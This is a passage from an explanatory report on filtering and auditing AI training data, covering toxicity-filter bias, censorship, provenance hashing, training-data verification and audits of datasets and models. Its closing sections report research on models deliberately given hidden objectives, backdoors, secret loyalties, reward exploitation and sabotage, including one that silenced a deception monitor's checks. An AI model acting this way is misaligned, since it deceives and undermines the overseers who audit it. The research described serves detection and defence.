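In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing pages that Perspective, a widely used tool for rating online comments, scored as toxic. Their mildest filter kept 85% of the pages and their strictest kept 22%. The strictest filter reduced the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 unprompted attempts from 16% to 4%. But the resulting model predicted text only about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

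Filtering made prediction worse for every group the team tested. Prediction worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, and more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than for sentences about actors. The unfiltered model had predicted the sentences about actresses and actors equally well. But filtering may also have benefited speakers of African American English. When the prompt was a tweet in that dialect, human raters gave the unfiltered model's continuations an average toxicity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the strictly filtered model's 0.02.

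After strong measures against toxicity, most of the passages that Perspective still scored as very toxic were harmless, according to the raters. About 30% of the flagged passages from the strictly filtered model contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to improve the score might mostly be removing harmless mentions of gay people.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2, although the model was made less toxic after pretraining, not by filtering its original data. One method roughly doubled the model's perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

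They blame the examples that researchers use to train toxicity classifiers. People who label the examples often mistake unfamiliar dialect for abuse. And because so much abuse targets minorities, words like "Muslim" and "gay" appear in many of the examples labelled toxic, so a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Filters that use these classifiers make the same mistakes.

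### How filtering changed the people in pictures

In 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company chose to remove too much rather than too little, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images broke none of OpenAI's rules.

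To see how filtering affected the results, OpenAI trained one version of an earlier image generator on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only images of men. Filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man". OpenAI suggested two possible causes. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased.

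OpenAI compensated by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had thinned out. If a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that an image came from the unfiltered collection, and gave the image a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%.

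Reweighting can't bring back a subject that a filter has removed completely, or the variety lost when a filter removes some of a subject's images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company relaxed its broad filters for DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against drawing women.

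### Whether newer classifiers do better

Classifiers usually remove much less text than C4's word list, but most still remove more mentions of women than of men. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters over Common Crawl pages and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. "Post-colonial" in the table includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

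| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, a classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality: resembles Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
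| Quality: resembles pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Pornography accounts for part of the gap between men and women. Among pages about Western women, the safety filters most often removed those about pornographic actors, and many developers would want those pages removed.

Perspective's rates are almost equal, but Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only sentences that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Welbl and colleagues removed everything above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. A classifier that treats groups about equally when it removes only the worst text may still treat them unequally at a stricter threshold.

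The quality filters removed far more than any safety filter. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, also suggests that quality filters may do more damage than safety filters. A model's ability to predict slang terms was related to the terms' quality-filter scores, but not significantly to their toxicity scores.

Larger classifiers don't seem to have solved the problem. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three safety classifiers on sentences that at least one of four older filters had flagged. The classifiers were built from 8-billion-parameter language models, and developers mostly use this kind to check chatbot conversations. All three flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, flagged 68% of the former and 44% of the latter. Two linguistics students read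 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the older filters had flagged.

A developer can't use the 88.5% figure to estimate how much of an ordinary corpus a filter would wrongly remove, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The differences between groups are also hard to interpret. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 96% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans. That may not reflect prejudice, because 99% of those sentences contained a word from C4's mostly sexual blocklist, and many of them may have come from pornographic sites.

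### Languages other than English

Classifiers trained mainly on English can misclassify idioms, dialects and slurs that a group has reclaimed, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026). One workaround is to translate the text into English and then use an English classifier. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), this beat classifying the original text in 13 of 16 languages. However, the comparison used the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Translating a web-scale corpus would also be expensive.

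*Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages, intended for checking translations. The researchers trained one version only on English and Spanish and tested it on 30 languages. On average, it gave a toxic sentence a higher score than a harmless one 82% of the time. That is impressive with so few training languages, but a filter this inaccurate would remove much harmless text from a corpus where toxic pages are rare.

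*Apertus* trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. Because the share is fixed, a language doesn't lose more documents when the classifier scores it too harshly overall. A dialect within that language can still lose more than 5% of its documents if the classifier scores it more harshly than the rest, and the filter removes 5% of each language's documents even if hardly any are toxic.

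### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter

Better classifiers could, in principle, remove abusive writing about people and keep harmless writing about them. In cybersecurity, even a perfect classifier might not be able to separate dangerous text from useful text, because the same text is often both.

A report on a software flaw usually explains the mistake, how someone could exploit it and how to fix it. Attackers want to know how to exploit the flaw, but defenders also need to know so they can test whether their own systems are vulnerable and whether the fix works. Even a description of the fix shows where the flaw was. Filtering out the whole subject would make a model worse at both attacking and protecting computers.

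Filtering smaller pieces of text wouldn't help much. Rathi and Radford could remove medical words and keep most biology because the two fields have partly different vocabularies. But descriptions of attack and defence use the same words, often in the same sentence. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues' sample includes a sentence advising people who have downloaded pirated software to switch off their antivirus program and firewall. This is bad advice, but a model that has seen it may be better at warning a user who receives the same instructions.

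Casper and colleagues list the overlap between hacking and defence as an open problem for filtering. They also ask whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless data, and whether filtering one field can damage a model's abilities in another. Both problems seem especially likely in cybersecurity. A model trained on enough ordinary code and bug reports might learn to exploit a bug without any training data about hacking. The filter would then have removed advice on defence without preventing attacks. Removing the bug reports too would probably make the model worse at programming.

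Casper and colleagues also don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. If they do, filtering would remove more useful text as models get larger.

Controlling who can use the knowledge may work better than removing it. Roland and colleagues confined cybersecurity, among other subjects, to its own module, so a company could switch that module on for security staff and off for the public. The company would still have to decide who counts as a defender, and a student or a volunteer who maintains free software might not qualify.

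### What the biology tests would miss

EleutherAI and Anthropic found that filtering in biology caused little or no loss on general tests, but these tests can miss a severe loss in one field. Suppose 1% of a test's questions are about virology, and filtering cuts a model's score on them from 45% to the 25% expected from guessing. The overall score falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

Tests of how well a model predicts text can also fail to show what filtering has removed. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on a model's output accepts every possible passage with a probability of at least *ε*, the model's loss on a passage of *n* tokens rises by at most −ln(*ε*)/*n* per token. A filter that rejected 99 out of 100 passages about actresses would add at most 0.046 per token to the loss on a 100-token passage, less than the 0.17 that their strictest training filter added even on the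 least toxic pages. A developer who saw such a small change might not realise that the system had almost stopped writing about actresses. The proof doesn't cover filtered training data, but Welbl and colleagues think similar concerns apply.

EleutherAI's biology results may be a better measure than the general tests of the useful knowledge that filtering removed. EleutherAI took the fall in the WMDP-Bio score as evidence that the filter worked, but the questions are about harmless knowledge, so the fall is also a loss to anyone who wanted to use the model for gene therapy research. The models were probably too small to help such a researcher much, but larger ones would have more useful knowledge to lose.

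### Filters as tools for censors

Whoever decides which subjects a filter removes may not have the public's interests in mind. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, an opinion paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that the methods researchers use to make AI safe also serve censors. The methods fit a model to somebody's values, whatever those values are. A classifier that finds pages about virology could find pages about a massacre if someone trained it on different examples.

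Ball and Hackemann consider several methods a censor could use, including refusal training and hidden instructions to a chatbot. Filtering pretraining data has the deepest effect but is the hardest to use, because the censor must control the whole training process and have enough money to train a new model. Filtering's durability, which makes it attractive against weapons, would also appeal to a censor, because a jailbreak can't recover a fact that the model never learned. This limits a libertarian view that Ball and Hackemann describe, in which jailbreaks protect freedom much as VPNs help people get around internet censorship.

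Chinese AI companies filter "problematic" information out of their training data and compile lists of keywords related to offences such as subverting state power, according to a 2024 Financial Times report. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never chose it. Some Western models censor their answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the text available for training.

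This is better evidence that censors filter data than that safety research helps them do it. Blocking keywords is an old technique, as C4's list shows. Classifiers that can recognise a viewpoint are newer and more worrying, and EleutherAI showed that filtering out a whole subject can take little compute. Ball and Hackemann ask for independent audits, tests that measure what models suppress, and competition between developers, not for an end to safety research.

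One reply to the censorship argument is that developers already choose what their models read. Olmo 3's pipeline discarded nearly all of its web documents, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. Such choices also affect whose writing is kept. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and pages shared on Reddit tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Deas and colleagues found that African American English makes up 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, a version selected for educational value. The dialect classifier's errors affect both figures, but a thirtyfold difference is large for a filter that wasn't meant to remove harmful text.

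If every corpus is already selective, leaving out the safety filter doesn't make a corpus neutral. Developers can only choose whether to disclose their criteria. EleutherAI disclosed that its blocklist included "inactivated vaccine", so a vaccine researcher can object. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most models came without the scripts needed to reproduce their filtering, which makes those models' criteria harder to challenge.

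The reply is only partly convincing, because a declared rule can still be censorship. China's 2023 regulations openly require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", and people there can't simply switch to Western models, which aren't available. Disclosure gives users more protection where they can choose another model or challenge the developer's decision.

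## What provenance records can and cannot show

Provenance records are supposed to show where a document came from and whether someone altered it after the crawl. A developer can publish every rule in its filters and still be unable to tell either. People who treat raw data as untrusted rely on provenance records because they are still useful after a filter has failed.

### The record for one page

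Suppose a developer collects the gardening blog's post about tomato blight. A full record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The post's web address |
| Collected | 3 November 2026, 14:07 |
| Hash of the raw page | 4be1… |
| Licence | None stated |
| First change | Extracted the text with version 2.1 of the software; new hash 9f2c… |
| Second change | Deleted a repeated footer; new hash c07a… |
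| Filters passed | Blocklist, language, quality |
| Used in | Corpus version 7; training runs A and C |

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record stable addresses and times for web text and to log every filter and change, so investigators can work out at which step poisoned data got in.

If a language model wrote a text, the provenance record should name the model. A developer worried about subliminal learning can then avoid training a new model on text from closely related models. But this only works for synthetic data that the developer generated or bought with good records. A crawler that collects an AI-written blog post can log the post's address but not which model wrote it.

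### How a hash reveals a change

SHA-256, a common hashing method, produces a 32-byte hash, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. If someone edits the stored blight post to add a sentence praising Citroën, its recomputed hash will no longer match the recorded one. The hashes for all 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's mix would fit in about 100 gigabytes.

An attacker who can edit the post may also be able to edit the hash stored beside it. The developer can guard against this with a signed manifest, which is a cryptographically signed list of files and their hashes. For a large corpus, software can hash the documents' hashes in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash, called the Merkle root, is left. Changing any document changes the root. The developer signs the root with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check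 the signature. Proving that one document belongs to a corpus of 10 billion takes about 34 other hashes, one for each level of pairing.

The developer could still rewrite its own records and sign them again. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) therefore suggests entering the hashes in a public log before training starts. The log would accept new entries but not allow changes to old ones. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a signed statement that covers the datasets, code and settings and includes the hash of the finished model file, so that nobody can attach one model's records to another.

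*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a small manifest in use, which lists 17 sources. When the author downloaded them again in July 2026, 15 matched their recorded hashes. No hash could establish the provenance of the other two, and the manifest relies on written documentation for them. Ordinary web pages are much less stable, as Carlini and colleagues found when they checked old image addresses.

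### From a bad source to the affected models

Suppose researchers link the gardening blog to a propaganda network. A developer with only a filter could block the site in future but might not know which of its existing models were trained on it. Full records would let the developer search for the address, find every document from the site, and list the corpora and training runs that used them. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool for scientific datasets that links data and models in both directions, so a user can start from either.

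Besides the models on the first list, the developer would need to find any versions fine-tuned from them, any synthetic data they generated, and any later models trained on that data. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a compromised model could pass a hidden loyalty to its successors this way. If another company's model wrote the text, the developer probably can't trace it any further, because developers often conceal their training data, as *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) points out.

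### What protecting the data costs

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping datasets on write-once storage, which lets people add files but not change or delete them. They also recommend requiring several people to approve any change to a dataset, keeping copies in different places, and recomputing the hashes regularly. They don't estimate how much these measures would slow developers down.

Some of the drawbacks are easy to predict. With write-once storage, correcting a mistake means storing a second copy, and a developer who discovers illegal images or private medical records in a dataset can't simply erase them. If changes need several people's approval, an engineer who finds a broken filter at night may have to wait until morning to fix it. Anyone who plants known malicious samples to test a filter has to track them and keep any that the filter misses out of the training data.

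Keeping a full record of training would take far more storage. Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving a copy of the model at every step would create major storage bottlenecks. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a model the size of EleutherAI's takes about 14 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies would take about 1.4 petabytes.

### How often the labels are wrong

Software can produce hashes and timestamps automatically, but a licence label usually depends on somebody filling in a form correctly. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), legal and machine-learning researchers checked the labels on 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. They report that GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where people find datasets, gave no licence for 69% to 72% of them. The researchers reduced this to about 30% by searching papers and project pages by hand.

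The sites' labels were too permissive for 29%, 27% and 16% of the datasets respectively. These figures include unlabelled datasets whose creators had restricted their use, but many existing labels were also wrong. On Hugging Face, 462 datasets had labels that allowed commercial use. The team confirmed 176 of these, found no licence at all for 164, and found that the other 122 were for non-commercial or academic use only. The last figure may be a little high, because the team treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which is disputed. Often, someone had mistaken a project's code licence for its data licence.

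Errors and omissions also spread as people reuse data. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application using the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Permissive licences survived to the application 95.1% of the time, but each stricter type of licence survived less than 7% of the time.

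Even a correct permissive label may not be enough, because these licences usually require including the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.3% of 1,015 permissively labelled datasets had both. The two 2026 audits could cover only models whose makers name their training datasets, about 7% of the models on Hugging Face.

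These audits suggest that any part of a record that a person has to fill in may be missing or wrong, although a missing licence doesn't make a dataset dangerous to learn from. Better cryptography wouldn't solve this problem. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under a licence that allowed almost any use, and a signed manifest would have proved only that nobody had changed that false label.

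### Proving what a model learned from

Even a perfect manifest doesn't prove that the developer trained on the data it lists. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a developer to convince an outside verifier that it did. The developer hands over the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). This avoids repeating the whole training run, which would cost too much to do often.

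The verifier first checks how training began. The developer has to hash every document and combine the hashes, then use the result to generate the model's random starting parameters and the order of the training documents. Changing a single character in one document would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't substitute a more acceptable dataset afterwards.

The next check uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just read. For a document *d*, the verifier calculates

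*M*(*d*) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on *d*

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the model reads *d*, then slowly fall. Testing 1% of the data this way would take about 1.3% of the computing used for the original training. If part of the run looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat the training between two checkpoints and compare the results.

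In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, these checks exposed invented checkpoints, two training runs spliced together, and false claims to have used data that was left out of training. Secretly added data was harder to detect, because the verifier can't test whether the model memorized documents that the verifier doesn't have. Large additions to one part of the run moved the model's parameters unusually far, and repeating that part revealed them, but small additions could go undetected. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would be less than 0.1% of the data used to train this GPT-2 model between two checkpoints.

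The method also requires the developer to trust the verifier with its data, code and model. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist until the model generates it.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents software meant to detect undeclared additions to the training data. The software records every update to the model in a signed chain and repeats a random sample of updates to check them. When it repeated 1% of updates, it almost always detected undeclared data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Training a 2-billion-parameter model took up to 19% longer with the software.

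Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly through training. A developer who cheated in 500 updates would have a 0.7% chance of avoiding every repeat (0.99^500), but one who cheated in ten would have a 90% chance. The system also relies on a checking program that runs on the developer's own computers and that the developer can't tamper with.

Neither system tests whether the data is safe. If the declared corpus already contained a poisoned comment, an honest developer would pass every check with a backdoored model.

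### Matching text and causing behaviour

An investigation may start with strange model output rather than a suspicious source. A developer that has kept the training corpus can search it for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open models. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

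OLMoTrace is fast because its team indexed the corpus in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the software can find a phrase without reading everything. OLMoTrace looks for the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. For example, when a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found documents containing the same words. Users can often follow a link to the original page and judge whether to trust it.

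Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. If a model recommends copper spray for blight in the same words as the gardening blog, it may have learned the advice from a dozen textbooks that worded it differently, so deleting the blog post might change nothing. Matching can also miss a document that did influence the model. For example, a list of numbers can make a model favor owls without containing any words about them.

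Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a model's moral judgements. About 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself, though the decision is also much shorter.

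Influence functions, which are older than OLMoTrace, address causes directly. They estimate how an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more. For a document *z* and an answer *q*, the estimated effect on the model's loss is

−∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the loss on the document changes with each parameter, and ∇*L*(*q*) does the same for the answer. *H* describes how changes in different parameters interact. A negative result means giving the document more weight would make the model more likely to write that answer.

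*H* is difficult to work with because it has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one that works on models with 70 billion parameters. But applying these methods to every document in a corpus of trillions of tokens is still difficult. Liu and colleagues chose text matching partly because influence functions required too much computation at that scale.

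The estimates can also be wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. *Concept Influence* (2026) had more success using influence methods to find small sets of fine-tuning examples that caused bad behaviour, and removing those examples reduced the behaviour.

How well tracing works also depends on the method. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, then tried to trace them from a request that triggered the backdoor. Gradient-based methods, such as influence functions, did poorly because the poisoned examples closely resembled the clean ones. A method that also used the model's internal activity found them with nearly 100% precision. This is a good result for an investigator who already has the trigger and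 a small dataset, but it doesn't show that the method would work on a web corpus.

Attribution methods can disagree, so someone could choose whichever one gives a convenient answer, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns. A company accused of copying a newspaper might prefer the method that shows the least influence from that newspaper.

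### Why a known source can still be unsafe

Some security advice treats a source's reputation as evidence about its content. RAND's *Data Provenance*, for example, includes citation counts and institutional affiliation among the signals that can help score a document's trustworthiness. Reputation is a reasonable first guess, but a respected newspaper's page can also include a comment planted by a stranger. A provenance record for the whole page would still give the newspaper's address and a valid hash. The record would be more useful if it listed the article and each comment separately, which current pipelines don't do.

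Most web text also has no signature from its author, so the record can't show what happened to it before the crawl. Common standards might eventually help. OASIS, an industry standards body, has a committee working on one for data provenance, with Microsoft and Red Hat among its members. But a standard can't add signatures to pages already published, and propagandists could still sign false articles.

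Provenance records let developers investigate a failure and sometimes limit the repair to the models that a bad source affected, but they are a poor substitute for a filter.

### Why repair may still mean retraining

Mahari and colleagues call training on data "largely irreversible". Banerjee and Aarne warn that developers may have to retrain a poisoned model from scratch, as do Graf and colleagues.

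Good records could sometimes reduce how much training has to be repeated. If the developer knows when the bad data first appeared in training and has an earlier checkpoint, they can restart from there. In EleutherAI's two-phase experiments, a bad source that appeared only in the short second phase would have meant repeating about 9% of the training. But if 250 poisoned pages were scattered at random through a whole corpus, the first would appear on average after only 0.4% of the training, and restarting from a checkpoint would save almost nothing.

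Developers can use provenance records to trace a problem only after someone notices it. A poisoned page's address, date and matching hash look no different from a clean page's, so even a developer with complete records has to examine the data and the model to know which pages to look up.

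## What audits of datasets and trained models find

A data audit searches a dataset for harmful or planted material, and a model audit tests a trained model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. Both can catch problems that filters missed. One data audit found child abuse images that had been in a public dataset for more than a year. Model audits are newer, and most of the evidence about them comes from models that researchers corrupted on purpose.

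### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-5B in 2022 as a much larger successor to LAION-400M. It lists more than five billion images by web address and caption, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION used a classifier to score how likely each image was to be unsafe and published the scores as safety tags, which let users decide which images to leave out.

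In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The investigation found at least 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. That is about one in every five million entries, so someone who checked a million entries at random would probably have found none. The true number is almost certainly higher. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers checked only part of the dataset and that the rest probably contained thousands more images.

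Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers found the images without looking at them, relying mainly on hashing tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA. PhotoDNA computes a fingerprint of an image and compares it with those of known abuse images. Unlike a cryptographic hash, the fingerprint still matches after someone resizes or recompresses the image. The team reported its matches to the American child protection organisation NCMEC, and NCMEC's Canadian counterpart confirmed them where it could.

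Outsiders could check LAION's list for child abuse images without asking permission because LAION had published it. They couldn't have done this with a company's private dataset. The check also relied on databases of known images that child protection organisations had spent years building. A match is strong evidence, but the method can't recognise an image that nobody has reported before.

LAION took the dataset offline, and in January 2024 its homepage still said that LAION-5B was under safety review (Gupta, 2024, *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*). In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. The removals didn't affect copies people had already downloaded or models they had already trained. The Stanford Internet Observatory recommends checking images against the databases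 while collecting a dataset, which would use the audit's method as a filter.

### Searching a whole corpus

Auditors can count and search the text in a dataset even when they have no database of known examples to match against, as is the case for most kinds of harmful text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, describes tools for doing both across an entire corpus and applies them to ten datasets totalling more than 35 terabytes.

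Counting can turn up problems that nobody suspected. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents were duplicates in two of the datasets they examined, including the English part of LAION-5B. Searching works better when an auditor already suspects something specific, such as a trigger phrase.

A few hundred fluent planted documents would probably escape both methods if nobody knew what to search for. Reading documents at random wouldn't help much either. If a corpus of 10 billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, an auditor would have to read about 28 million to have an even chance of seeing one. The trained model is therefore worth examining too, because a successful attack will have changed its behaviour even if the documents responsible are impossible to find.

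### Behavioural and white-box audits

In a behavioural, or black-box, audit, the auditor prompts the model and studies its answers. In a white-box audit, the auditor also examines the model's parameters or internal activity. Banerjee and Aarne expect standard tests to detect a systematic political bias fairly easily. They worry more about backdoors and "secret loyalties", in which a model advances an attacker's goals without needing a trigger.

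The best-known test of auditing is a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate the model, and three of them found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

The three successful teams had the model's parameters and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The extra access seems to have helped, but the teams received both together, so the result doesn't show how much the data contributed. One team's failure is also weak evidence that prompting can't work. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a second game in which prompting wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

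Games with human teams are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. All the models were also trained not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

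| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Having it write many users' messages instead of replies | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of many of its answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering its internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural, and each used a second language model to write varied prompts. They seem to work partly by getting a model to reproduce something like its training data. When the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers was made to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16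 of another.

White-box tools helped in some cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 investigations by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments. Honesty steering made the audits worse because the steered models' outputs often included false confessions, which led the agent to waste time on false leads.

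How a model had learned its behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools did. The agent did best on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had been trained less strongly not to confess it, succeeding 51.3% of the time on average. On models that had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know how an attacker corrupted a model therefore can't know which of these rates applies.

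Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues didn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none. They also warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually from a large corpus. An earlier agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

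### Why a human auditor found more

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two benign versions. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

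The researcher classified all five correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI models for deception, and the saboteur stopped the crashes by making the program's checks return nothing.

The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. Its notes on individual conversations usually described the sabotage correctly, but that evidence was lost when the auditor combined its notes on thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. Companies that audit models automatically could easily miss sabotage in the same way, because a backdoor that affects one conversation in a thousand barely changes an average.

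Treutlein and colleagues meant this test to be easy. They hadn't trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing, and one model referred to its "hidden goal" in its written reasoning.

### Auditing models trained on disguised data

The Phantom Transfer experiments are more relevant to data filtering because the poisoned data had already passed nearly every filter. Draganov and colleagues audited two kinds of model. The first had learned to express admiration for Ronald Reagan from short, harmless-looking answers that never mentioned him. The second had a backdoor that made it favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

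The simplest audit was to ask the models questions such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" and have GPT-5 judge whether something was wrong. The table shows how often GPT-5 flagged a problem. The last row gives the results for a clean model in each set of tests.

| Model | Always admires Reagan | Has the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% |
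| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, clean | 30% | 10% |

Direct questions exposed a constant bias that filters had missed, but in three of the four models they did little or nothing to expose the backdoor. This is unsurprising, since none of the questions mentioned Reagan. Even when the judge detected a problem, it often couldn't identify what it was. It named Reagan in 40% of its explanations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma 3 and none for the other two. It never correctly identified a backdoor from the answers to direct questions.

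Petri did worse. On a 0-to-10 scale of how much attention a model needed, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 with the standard settings, whether or not they had the backdoor, and the clean model scored 6.4. The only clean model was a version of Gemma 3, so some of the other models' differences from it may not come from poisoning.

These results qualify Banerjee and Aarne's view that bias is easy to detect. An auditor who asks about loyalties may detect that something is wrong but would still need to work out what the model is biased towards.

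### Scanning for backdoors

Some auditors look for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs a model's parameters but no advance knowledge of the trigger or what it does.

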